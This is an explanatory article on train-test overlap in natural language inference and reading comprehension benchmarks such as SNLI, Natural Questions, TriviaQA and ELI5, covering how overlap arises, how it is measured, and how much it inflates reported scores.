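# Train-test overlap in natural language inference and reading benchmarks

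## What train-test overlap is and when it raises a score

Researchers compare language systems on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled examples, or items. A system learns from one part, the training set, and then answers the items in another, the test set. People use the test score to predict how well the system will do on text it was not trained on.

Train-test overlap is any content that a test item shares with training data, from the whole item down to one pair of words. Some overlap is harmless, but some lets a system answer from memory, so its score overestimates how well it will do on new items. Overlap is common in natural language inference and reading comprehension, two long-established kinds of benchmark, mostly because of how people produce the items.

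### Inference and reading benchmarks

Natural language inference (NLI) asks whether one sentence follows from another. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. Take the premise "A girl in a yellow raincoat is feeding ducks at the edge of a pond." Three hypotheses for it might be:

- "A child is near some water." The premise makes this true, so the label is entailment.
- "The girl comes to the pond every Sunday." The premise leaves this open, so the label is neutral.
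- "The girl is asleep in bed." The premise rules this out, so the label is contradiction.

The standard is an ordinary reader's judgment, not strict logic. One girl could be asleep in bed while another feeds ducks, so the contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same girl at the same moment. To address this, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) tied both sentences to a single photographed scene in the Stanford corpus (SNLI), which they introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. For every test item, they also collected four labels besides the writer's own and made a label official if at least three of the five agreed. About 2 percent of the items they checked this way had no majority.

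Some reading benchmarks give the system a question and a passage that contains the answer. In *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which was built from Wikipedia, one item pairs a paragraph about precipitation with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the system has to pick out the word "gravity". Other benchmarks withhold the passage, and they can use the same questions. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) tested a system on SQuAD's development questions without the paragraphs, so the system had to find the answer somewhere in five million Wikipedia articles.

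Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, call systems that look things up in this way open-book and systems that answer from their own parameters closed-book. Factual knowledge and memorized training questions are hardest to tell apart in closed-book systems, because these systems have only what they learned in training.

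### Why items come in families

Most large NLI datasets begin with seed sentences from existing text. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how annotators receive a seed sentence and a label, then write a new sentence that has that relation to the seed. SNLI's seeds are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs, and each worker who saw a caption wrote one hypothesis per label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method for MultiNLI, with premises from ten genres, including telephone transcripts and travel guides.

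As a result, items form families with a common source. *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025) reports that a version of SNLI that replaces captions with the photographs they describe has 31,783 images, 157,567 premises and 565,286 hypotheses, or between three and four hypotheses per caption and about eighteen per photograph. Reading benchmarks have families too. SQuAD's workers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph, and its 107,785 questions come from 536 articles, or about 200 per article.

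If a dataset maker ignores the families and splits the items at random, each item might go to training with probability 0.9 and to test with probability 0.1. For a test item with two siblings, the chance that neither sibling is in training is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so 99 percent of such items have at least one sibling in the training set. In families of eighteen, virtually every test item does.

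Having sentences from the same document in both the training and test sets can raise scores substantially. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) used AIMed, a set of sentences about interacting proteins that earlier researchers had shuffled at random. When they instead kept all the sentences from each document together in either the training set or the test set, the F-scores of three models, which combine precision and recall, fell by 13 to 14 points.

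SNLI and MultiNLI use a group split, which is meant to keep every item with a given premise in the same part, though *Visually Grounded Generation of Entailments from Premises* (2019) reports that some SNLI premises appear in both training and test. SQuAD's makers divided the articles before anyone wrote a question. But a group split prevents overlap only in the attribute it groups by. Flickr30k, from which SNLI draws premises, has five captions for each photograph, and *Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) reports that in SNLI's original split, every photograph used for a validation or test item is also used for training items.

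### Levels of overlap

A test item can overlap with training data at several levels, including the photograph and the caption. In this example, the test item pairs the duck-pond premise with the hypothesis "A child is near some water."

| Level | What the training data might contain |
|---|---|
| Whole item | The same premise and hypothesis, with the same label |
| One sentence | The same premise with "The girl is asleep in bed", or the same hypothesis under a premise about a beach |
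| Source document or image | A different caption of the same photograph |
| Word pair | An unrelated item with "girl" in the premise and "child" in the hypothesis |
| Paraphrase | "A little girl in a yellow mac throws bread to some ducks by a pond", with "There is a kid close to the water" |

A benchmark's measured overlap depends greatly on the unit counted. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) reports overlap in a benchmark for rating how similar two sentences are under a stated condition. In that benchmark, 27.08 percent of test sentences and 40.75 percent of test conditions also occur in training, but only 0.38 percent of sentence pairs and 0.042 percent of complete items (two duplicates) do.

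Counting overlap at the wrong level can also hide it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes a benchmark of 950 rows, each with a problem in words and a candidate translation into formal code. No problem identifier appears in both the benchmark and the training data, but 298 rows (31.4 percent) have exactly the same problem text as a training row, because the builders reused 34 of the problem statements under new identifiers.

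Irrelevant text can also hide a match. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports overlap in bAbI, a set of synthetic reading tasks. In the task on relative positions, 23.2 percent of the test samples were also in the training set. In the path-finding task, 80.2 percent of the test story-question pairs matched a training pair after each story was reduced to the sentences relevant to the question.

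Paraphrases are the hardest kind of overlap to search for because matching the wording no longer helps find them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate when it has the same logical core as a test item but a different surface form, so that "learning to solve it suffices to solve the test item".

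### When overlap inflates a score

Inflation is the part of a test score that would vanish if the model had not trained on the overlapping material. Overlap inflates a score only if the shared part carries information about the label that would not help the model on new material.

Two invented premises show the difference. Suppose "A bus has stopped in the snow" appears in training with three hypotheses, one for each label, and in the test set with a fourth. Memorising the labels that go with this premise does not help a model label the fourth hypothesis, because each label appeared equally often. Now suppose "The museum is closed on Mondays" appears in training with five contradictions and one neutral hypothesis, because its writer found contradictions easier, and its test hypotheses have the same mix. A model that recognises the premise can answer "contradiction" without reading the hypothesis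 and be right five times out of six. This shortcut does not help with a premise the model has never seen.

Shared premises can reveal test labels even when each premise's examples are balanced across labels. If a premise has exactly one hypothesis for each of three labels, and a random split puts two of them in training and the third in the test set, the third label can be inferred by elimination. Whether real models exploit this has to be tested.

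Overlapping text does not always reveal the answer to a test item. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) examines sentences in which a system must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. An exact copy of such a sentence in a model's pretraining text is just as ambiguous, so it doesn't reveal the answer. The models did score 3 to 10 percent higher on items for which the researchers found similar text, so related sentences may help even where a copy does not. In a film-review benchmark, Elangovan and colleagues' word-based similarity measure rated the training item "good movie" as identical to the test item "it's still not a good movie". A model that relied on this match would get the sentiment wrong.

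The medical questions in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) consist of chains of linked facts, and some of these links also occur in training questions. Accuracy was 82.0 percent on questions that shared no links with training questions and 78.4 percent on those that shared a chain of three. Only 1 percent of the questions shared a three-link chain, so the lower score means little. The lack of a clear upward trend in accuracy as overlap grew is more informative.

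Spiesberger and colleagues tested the condition experimentally. They fine-tuned a model on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over stories, and accuracy on those items rose from 66.0 percent to about 86 percent. Training on texts with similar topics was not enough to produce this gain. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate texts that an automatic measure ranked closest to MuSR items gave 68.6 percent with texts from one source and 65.3 percent with texts from another.

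Some content shared between training and test sets carries information about the label and also helps beyond the benchmark. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, point out that a dog really is an animal, and that a model has to learn such things from somewhere. A model that picks up the pair "dog" and "animal" in training and uses it on a test item has learned a fact about English. This overlap is fine if the score is meant to show skill with new sentences, but it is a problem if the score is meant to show that the model can work out relations between words it has not seen paired. For reasons like this, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, prefer the neutral word "overlap" to "contamination" and call it "not necessarily a negative". That seems right, because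 whether a score is inflated depends on what it is meant to measure.

### The arithmetic

Once a search has sorted the test items into overlapping ones and clean ones, the total score is a weighted average of the two:

total accuracy = p × accuracy on overlapping items + (1 − p) × accuracy on clean items

Suppose 300 of a test set's 1,000 items overlap with the training data, so the overlapping share, p, is 0.3. A model answers 270 of those correctly (90 percent) and 420 of the 700 clean ones (60 percent). Its total is 690 out of 1,000, or 69 percent, 9 points above its clean score. The difference always equals p times the gap in accuracy between the two groups, in this case 0.3 × 30 points.

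A large p therefore need not raise a score much. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, p is 31.4 percent, but the overlapping rows are only slightly easier, and the researchers calculate that they raise the pooled score by 0.006. The effect was much larger for a closed-book model that Lewis and colleagues tested on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions, although p was almost the same. There, 32.5 percent of the test questions have a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. The model scored 67.6 percent on those questions and 26.5 percent overall, which implies a score of well under 10 percent on the rest, about 20 points below its overall score.

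However, the identity does not show why the two groups differ. Overlapping items may be easier or have a different mix of classes, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) warns about its own comparison of duplicated and clean images. The identity can also miss a real effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on exact copies of half of MuSR, its accuracy reached 87.9 percent on that half and 87.3 percent on the half it had not seen. Both figures are more than 20 points above its accuracy before fine-tuning, but the identity would show almost no effect because the gap between the halves is only 0.6 points.

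### Two things that are not train-test overlap

In NLI, "word overlap" usually means the share of a hypothesis's words that also occur in its own premise, which is a comparison within one item rather than between training and test data. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, write it as |h ∩ p| / |h|, where h and p are the words of the hypothesis and of the premise.

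Models learn to rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model of the period, on MultiNLI and tested it on SNLI items in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. It classified 99.7 percent of the entailments correctly, but only 13.3 percent of the non-entailments. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the example of "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail "The actor paid the judge" although it contains every word of it. They attribute this reliance on overlap largely to MultiNLI's training set, where 2,158 items support the rule that such hypotheses follow and 261 contradict it. A model can apply this rule to entirely new sentences, because an item can have complete word overlap even if neither of its sentences appears in the training set.

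Annotation artifacts, the other source of confusion, are patterns that people leave when they write hypotheses to fit an assigned label. Workers who need a false sentence often use "not" or "nobody", and Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could correctly label about two thirds of SNLI's hypotheses without seeing a premise. Language models that write hypotheses also leave such patterns, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "no" and "never" among the strongest signs of contradiction.

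Saxon and colleagues call this problem "label leakage", which is easy to confuse with "data leakage", the term Elangovan and colleagues use for train-test overlap. The two problems need different remedies. Keeping each premise in a single part of the dataset stops a model from benefiting from a premise it memorized in training, but it does not remove artifacts, because people working from the same instructions wrote the hypotheses in both the training and test sets.

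## Repeated questions and answers in reading benchmarks

A benchmark can repeat a question in different words. Natural Questions does so partly because its questions are Google queries. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, took queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short period. Other people probably ask the same questions in different words, and those versions can enter the collection too. The makers ensured only that no two questions were identical strings, then randomly assigned the questions to training, development and test sets.

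Lewis and colleagues measured how much repetition this leaves in three datasets with random splits. The datasets were the open-domain version of Natural Questions, in which a system gets the question without a Wikipedia page; TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia websites; and WebQuestions, whose questions come from a search engine.

### Counting the repeats

A test item has answer overlap if at least one of its accepted answers is also an accepted answer to a training question. A program can count this after lowercasing the answers and removing punctuation and articles. Question overlap is stricter because it requires a training question that paraphrases the test question and has the same answer.

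Programs do not find paraphrases reliably, so three expert annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset. For each test question, they read up to 50 training questions whose answers matched the test answer, contained it or formed part of it. If there were no such training questions, the test question counted as new. Two people annotated a sample of 100 questions and agreed 93 percent of the time.

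| Dataset | Training questions | Test questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 3,610 | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 11,313 | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | 2,032 | 27.5% | 57.9% |

TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because it accepts more versions of each answer. It accepts 13.7 per question on average, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions, so its answers have more chances to match.

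Of 100 overlapping question pairs the researchers examined, 81 differed by only a word or two, like "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and 5 required real inference. Test questions in Natural Questions that have any repeats have 2.8 on average.

The annotators sometimes paired questions that do not mean the same thing. For example, they matched "where was bin laden found and killed?" with "what country was osama bin laden killed in?", although the shared answer, Abbottabad, is a city. Such pairs can still inflate scores, because a system that had memorised the training item would get the test item right.

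### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on test questions with question overlap, those with answer overlap only, and those with neither. They used exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to an accepted answer after the same clean-up.

Three of the systems, FiD, RAG and DPR, are open-book and search Wikipedia, while BART and the much larger T5-11B are closed-book. The researchers also built two lookup systems, which find the most similar training question and return its answer. One compares questions by their words, giving rare words more weight (TF-IDF), and the other by embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. All these systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are history as a measure of what language models can do. They are still useful for showing where a total comes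 from. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in percent:

| System | All questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup by embedding | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
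| Lookup by TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The embedding lookup can only return answers from the training set, yet it slightly outscored BART here and on TriviaQA (28.9 against 26.7). It scored a point lower than BART on WebQuestions. BART's scores on the three groups are also close to the lookup's, which suggests that BART learned little from fine-tuning beyond the training pairs. T5-11B had the highest score on repeated questions, but it had also trained on the development questions, which the overlap count left out.

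RAG's total can be rebuilt from its parts. Repeated questions make up 32.5 percent of the test set. Another 31.1 percent (63.6 minus 32.5) have answer overlap only, and the remaining 36.4 percent have neither. Weighting the three scores by these shares gives

0.325 × 70.7 + 0.311 × 34.9 + 0.364 × 24.8 = 23.0 + 10.9 + 9.0 = 42.9

The reported total is 44.5, which differs from the calculated total because the 32.5 percent comes from the 1,000 annotated questions and the 63.6 percent from the whole test set. With either total, repeated questions account for about half of RAG's correct answers, or 23 of the 43 or 44 per hundred questions. The same calculation gives 46 percent for FiD, 71 percent for T5-11B and 86 percent for BART.

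RAG would have got some of the repeated questions right anyway, so not all of those correct answers are inflation. Its score on all questions without a repeat works out at 29.5, compared with 42.9 on the whole test set. If the repeated questions are otherwise no easier than the rest, overlap inflates RAG's score by about 13 points. On the same assumption, it inflates FiD's by about 10 and BART's by about 20. Overlap also hides differences between systems. FiD leads BART by 25 points on the whole test set but by about 36 on questions without a repeat.

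This assumption is doubtful. Questions that people ask in many versions are probably about better-known things. Lewis and colleagues expect frequent answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, to be rarer in the no-overlap group, which would make that group harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The estimates of 10, 13 and 20 points are therefore probably too high.

A training experiment in *PAQ* (2021) avoids the problem by comparing the same groups of questions as the training changes. The researchers generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia and trained BART on them together with Natural Questions. Its score on no-overlap questions rose from 0.8 to 9.4, while its score on repeated questions fell from 67.6 to 52.8. They then trained it further on Natural Questions alone. The score on repeated questions recovered to 69.8, but the no-overlap score fell to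 7.5, and the score on questions where only the answer overlapped fell from 24.4 to 22.2. The total rose from 28.2 to 32.7, which hid the model's decline on new questions.

### What makes a new question hard

A test question that doesn't repeat a training question can still consist entirely of parts that appear in training questions. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) broke each question into its question word, its verb, any entities with a Wikipedia page, and any remaining phrases. They then compared these parts with the training questions and had four expert annotators check the results.

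- An overlap question has all its parts in one training question, of which it is a paraphrase.
- A compositional question has parts that all occur in training, but never together in one question.
- A novel-entity question names something that no training question mentions.

The question "When is the next scandal episode coming out" is compositional because the training set contains the same question about the series Fairy Tail, as well as other questions that mention Scandal.

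On Natural Questions, FiD scored 78.9 percent on overlap questions, 47.7 on novel-entity questions and 40.0 on compositional ones. The other open-book systems also scored higher on novel-entity questions than on compositional ones. Closed-book systems did better on compositional questions. T5-11B scored 17.5 on these and 12.6 on novel-entity questions, and BART scored 5.9 and 3.4. This makes sense because a retrieved passage can supply information about an entity that wasn't in the system's training data.

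Liu and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar names themselves were the obstacle for FiD by replacing them with familiar ones in 100 novel-entity questions and the accompanying passages. FiD gave the same answer in 73 percent of cases. Some of the other answers changed because of faults in the swapping procedure.

Errors on compositional questions had a different cause. Many of these questions are about countries, and Wikipedia has many relevant passages about countries that contain plausible wrong answers. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answered 2.2 million, which is the number of farms, although another passage from the same article gave 3.2 million farmers. Half of the development questions that mention the "US" are also ambiguous, often because the answer depends on the year. So the gap between overlap and compositional questions is partly due to hard or unclear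 questions, not just memorization.

Retrieval also accounts for part of the difference. The DPR retriever's top 20 passages included one containing the answer for 89.5 percent of overlap questions, compared with about 75 percent of the other two kinds. DPR learned retrieval using the training questions, so a repeated question may help an open-book system find the passage as well as recall the answer.

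Liu and colleagues also report that 63.2 percent of T5-11B's answers to compositional questions occur in the training data, and they take this as a sign that closed-book models fall back on answers to similar-looking questions. But by Lewis and colleagues' counts, about 46 percent of the correct answers to unrepeated questions also occur in the training set (31.1 out of 67.5), so T5-11B's rate is only about 17 percentage points above that baseline.

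### Repeated questions with long answers

Repetition can be even more common in datasets with paragraph-length answers. ELI5 is a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and its creators had tried to remove duplicates by comparing weighted word counts. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) searched again with a neural retriever. They retrieved the seven closest training questions for each of 300 validation questions and asked three crowdworkers whether the questions in each pair were the same, related or neither. They found that 81 percent of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and the rest had a training question on a similar topic.

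That rate depends a good deal on who or what judges the questions. Agreement among the crowdworkers was only fair, although the researchers checked the labels by hand. An automatic paraphrase classifier found a repeat for just 46 percent of the same 300 questions because it missed paraphrases with very different wording or syntax.

Krishna and colleagues then tried copying answers from the training set, scoring them with ROUGE-L, which is based on sequences of words shared with a reference answer. Taking the longest answer attached to the seven nearest training questions scored 21.1 on the validation set, while two systems that retrieve Wikipedia passages scored 16.1 and 18.5. The researchers' own system, which topped the public leaderboard at the time, scored 24.4. It still scored 24.2 when random Wikipedia paragraphs replaced its retrieved passages, so it made almost no use of them. Krishna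 and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap, since a model that has already seen an answer depends less on retrieved passages. On short-answer questions, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that FiD could not answer most questions when given random passages.

The system scored 24.3 on validation questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on those without. If overlap were helping this much, one would expect higher scores on the repeated questions. The result is weak evidence against inflation, however, because the group without a paraphrase had only 53 questions. ROUGE-L also barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, so it could easily miss the effect of a memorised answer. An answer that only repeated the question five times scored 20.0. The best system outscored human-written answers (24.4 against 21.2), although people preferred the human answers in 68 percent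 of comparisons and the system's in 14 percent.

*New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) used a sentence-embedding search to confirm the overlap in ELI5 and reported much less overlap between the training and validation sets of a newer version.

### Questions that come with a passage

A system given a passage with the question can find the answer there, so it needs to rely less on memory. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) examined whether BART can answer such questions when its training data contained nothing similar. They also included multiple-choice questions.

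They gave every pair of a test item and a training item a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × (similarity of the questions + similarity of the answers) / 2

Here each question includes its passage or options, and both similarities are cosines between embeddings. Identical items score 100. The questions "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?" and "Which weather instrument measures air pressure?", which both have the answer "barometer", score 95.

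After reading the closest pairs at various thresholds, the researchers kept only test items whose similarity score with the nearest training item was below 60. They also dropped any item whose answer shared a word with that training item. This left 652 of 3,277 items in DROP, a test of numerical reasoning over paragraphs, and 197 of 1,688 in ROPES, which tests whether readers can apply a described cause and effect to a new situation.

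Hartill and colleagues compared two versions of BART on these low-similarity items. Comparing the items with the full test sets would have mixed up the effects of memory and difficulty, as with Natural Questions. Both versions were trained on the same mixture of question-answering datasets, and one was also trained on two synthetic datasets that teach simple arithmetic and comparison. On the low-similarity items, the extra training raised the score from 41.7 to 45.5 on DROP and from 41.9 to 52.6 on ROPES. Scores on five other test sets did not change significantly. Nothing in the added data resembled these items, so the gains are hard to explain by recall.

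The version without the extra training scored 40.2 on all DROP items and 41.7 on the low-similarity ones, so it did not show the sharp drop that BART showed on new closed-book questions. The comparison is rough because the items differ, but having a passage does seem to make a model less dependent on overlap between test and training questions.

The DROP result, however, leaves out questions with numerical answers, even though DROP tests numerical reasoning. The researchers removed all of these questions because common small numbers match training answers so often that the filter would have discarded most of them anyway. The similarity score is also limited to finding cases where memory would give the right answer, but relying on memory can also produce wrong answers. Hartill and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which removing near-duplicates from the training data raised scores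 on test items that resembled the duplicates but had different answers.

Datasets that supply a passage with each question can also repeat items between training and evaluation. Hartill and colleagues found test or development items in RACE and BoolQ that were identical to training items. SQuAD is divided by article, yet it has a development question that paraphrases a training question on the same text. Because of such duplicates, *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions* (Hartill, 2024) tests models only on datasets they were not trained on.

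### The same datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these question sets, and whether the old overlap rates apply depends on what a model trained on. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) trains on 90 percent of TriviaQA's 87,622 training pairs and tests on the same 11,313 questions that Lewis and colleagues sampled, so about a third of those questions should have a paraphrase in the training data. It also tests on Natural Questions, but the 32.5 percent overlap rate does not apply there because the training questions came from elsewhere.

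Smaller training sets contain fewer repeats of test questions. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses 4,609 randomly chosen TriviaQA questions, randomly split into about 3,400 for training and 1,000 for testing. If a test question has one paraphrase somewhere in TriviaQA, the chance that the paraphrase is in the training set is about 4 percent. The same split carries a greater risk of overlap on the paper's other dataset, QuALITY. Its 4,609 questions cover 265 books and articles, about 17 per text, so nearly every test question will have a training question about the same text.

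*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses Natural Questions and TriviaQA to test whether an intervention makes a language model more or less factual. If the model has never trained on a benchmark's training questions, their overlap with the test questions is irrelevant. It then matters whether the test questions or their answers were in the pretraining text, which is harder to check.

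For *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers avoided that difficulty by training a language model on documents about made-up events and measuring how well it then predicted answers to questions about them. The model improved less when they held out whole events than when they held out only some documents and still covered every event. A model can therefore do better on a question because it has read about the same facts in another document, even if it never trained on any questions.

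### Users repeat questions too

People often repeat questions, so one could argue that a test without repeats misstates how a system will perform in use. *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025) cites earlier research in which about 33 percent of web search queries were repeats. For *MeanCache* (2024), researchers had 20 regular ChatGPT users analyse their own histories, which contained more than 27,000 queries in total. On average, 31 percent of a user's queries closely resembled one that the same user had sent before. The participants included professors and graduate students, so the figure may not hold for the public. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes the same redundancy across users, who send queries like "Tell me about the history of Hawaii" and "What is the history of Hawaii?"

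Systems that exploit repetition can also be good products. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with a track for the smallest system that could answer 25 percent of questions correctly. The winning system stored generated question-answer pairs and returned the answer to the stored question closest to the one asked.

Remembering answers to common questions is useful, as the objection says, but this does not mean that a benchmark's total score predicts performance in use. The share of repeats in a test set depends on how its makers built it and may not match the share in real traffic. Natural Questions contains no exact repeats, which are the most common kind in real traffic, and no queries shorter than eight words. Repetition also varies greatly by subject. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025)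 reports that a store of past answers in a working system could serve 55 percent of requests for code, 12 percent of conversational chat and 6 percent of medical queries.

Separate scores for repeated and unrepeated questions let readers estimate a system's total score at the repeat rate they expect in use. At a repeat rate of 6 percent, RAG would score about 32 percent and BART about 9. At 55 percent, RAG would score about 52 and BART about 40. The benchmark's own totals, 44.5 and 26.5, match neither case. A total therefore indicates performance in use only if the repeat rate there is similar to the benchmark's. The score on unrepeated questions indicates how well a system answers new questions, and the score on repeated ones shows how well it recalls what it learned.

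Even this calculation somewhat overstates how well a system would perform in use. A repeated test question matches a training question that a person answered, but a user's repeated question may match only an earlier query that the system itself answered, perhaps wrongly. The system may also return the stored answer to a different question that merely looks similar, which *MemBoost* (2026) names as a main risk of reusing answers.

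A random split also ignores the order in which people asked their questions. In use, a repeated question always comes after the training data, and the right answer may have changed in between, as it will have for a question about the next episode of a television series. The competition organisers collected a new test set in the same way as Natural Questions but had it labelled slightly later, in early 2019. Min and colleagues report that the baseline systems did slightly worse on it.

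## Premises, passages and images shared between training and test

A test item can pair a new hypothesis or question with a text or image that the model saw in training. The shared part is usually the premise in inference benchmarks and the passage in reading benchmarks.

### What a shared premise gives away

Suppose the premise about the girl feeding ducks appears in training with the hypothesis "There are birds at the pond", labelled entailment. If the test hypothesis is "Some birds are near the water", a model that has memorised the training item can reuse its label. The model has also learned a little about the scene, so it may reject "The pond is deserted" without processing the premise again. It can get both answers right just by recognising the premise, although the items are meant to test whether it can read one.

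A program that works by elimination doesn't even need the test hypothesis. Suppose a dataset maker had split SNLI's groups of three hypotheses, one per label, at random, with 90 percent of items going to training. A test item would have both its siblings in training with probability 0.81, which would settle its label. With one sibling in training (probability 0.18), a guess between the two remaining labels would be right half the time, and with none (0.01), a blind guess would be right a third of the time. The expected accuracy is

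0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.903

or 90 percent for a program that never looks at a test hypothesis.

A neural network is unlikely to find this rule through ordinary training, which rewards it for reproducing the labels in the training set. If it memorises anything about a premise, it will be the labels paired with it in training, say entailment and neutral. The test item then has the remaining label, contradiction, so memorising lowers the score. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, warn of the same effect in WNLI, a small pronoun task whose development set shares some hypotheses with its training set. Sharing a premise can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which labels the shared items have and how the model uses them.

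### Captions and photographs in SNLI

Bowman and colleagues report that each Flickr30k caption occurs in only one of SNLI's three parts, so a model should not be able to label test items by remembering their premises or by elimination. The precaution was sensible, because even simple models could memorise this dataset. One of their classifiers, using words and word pairs, labelled 99.7 percent of the training items correctly but only 78.2 percent of the test items.

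But with five captions to a photograph, a split by caption hardly ever keeps a photograph out of training. SNLI's development and test sets have 20,000 items between them. At three hypotheses per caption, that is about 6,700 captions, or 4.2 percent of Flickr30k's 158,915. If the makers chose those captions at random, the chance that all five captions of a given photograph were among them is

0.042⁵ ≈ 0.00000013

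or about 1 in 8 million. There are 31,783 photographs, so the chance that even one of them is missing from the training set is about 0.4 percent. The complete overlap that Xie and colleagues found is therefore what a random split by caption would almost certainly produce.

Each test caption describes a photograph that has four other captions, nearly all of them in the training set. Each caption has 3.6 hypotheses on average, so a typical test item shares its photograph with about 14 training hypotheses.

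Some captions may also be in both parts, though with different hypotheses, according to *Visually grounded generation of entailments from premises* (Jafaritazehjani, Gatt and Tanti, 2019), which gives no count. This contradicts Bowman and colleagues, who say that each caption occurs in only one part. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018), which the same three people wrote with six others, repeats Bowman and colleagues' claim.

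Both statements could be true if different captions sometimes have the same wording. Two photographs might each have the caption "A man is playing a guitar", and a split by caption number would treat these as separate captions.

The dataset sizes fit this explanation. Vu and colleagues' version of SNLI has 182,167 entailment items for training, 3,329 for development and 3,368 for testing. Jafaritazehjani and colleagues say that they grouped the premises by photograph and split the data again, but they report the same training and development totals, and a test set of 3,291. A new split would be very unlikely to reproduce both totals exactly. They seem instead to have removed 77 test items whose premises also occur in training and otherwise kept SNLI's division, in which case training and test still share photographs.

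If so, repeated premises affect 2.3 percent of the entailment items in the test set, so they can have raised accuracy on entailment items by at most 2.3 points. But the researchers do not describe such a removal, so the contradiction is unresolved.

### Splitting by photograph

Xie and colleagues' dataset, SNLI-VE, uses the photograph itself as the premise, so with SNLI's original split, every test premise would also have been a training premise. They therefore put each photograph in only one part, using a split from earlier research on matching images with sentences.

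| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 29,783 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Items | 529,527 | 17,858 | 17,901 |

All of the roughly 18 hypotheses for each photograph go into the same split, so 1,000 photographs are enough for a test set nearly twice the size of SNLI's. The three labels remain almost equally common in every split.

Vu and colleagues added photographs to the captions but kept SNLI's own splits, so their models that used images had trained on nearly every photograph in the test set. They report that visual information helps, but some of that benefit may come from recognising familiar photographs, which would not carry over to new ones.

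The benchmark could still be gamed in other ways after the new split. In an earlier paper on the same dataset, *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2018) report that a model given only the hypothesis scored 67.0 percent on the test set. Their best model, which also saw the photograph, scored 71.4 percent.

### Do shared photographs help a model that only reads?

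SNLI is usually used with text-only models, which do not take the photographs as input. To measure how the overlap affects their scores, one would train the same model on SNLI's split and on a split by photograph, with training sets of equal size, and compare the results. Xie and colleagues designed their split for models that take images as input, and their results do not include this comparison. The available evidence is indirect.

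Classifiers that see only the hypothesis seem to gain little from photographs shared between training and test. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored about two thirds on the original split, and Xie and colleagues' model scored about the same when all the test photographs were new. If such classifiers had been benefiting from other hypotheses about the same photograph, the score should have fallen. The two classifiers differ, though, so the comparison could hide a small effect, and it is weak evidence about models that also read the premise.

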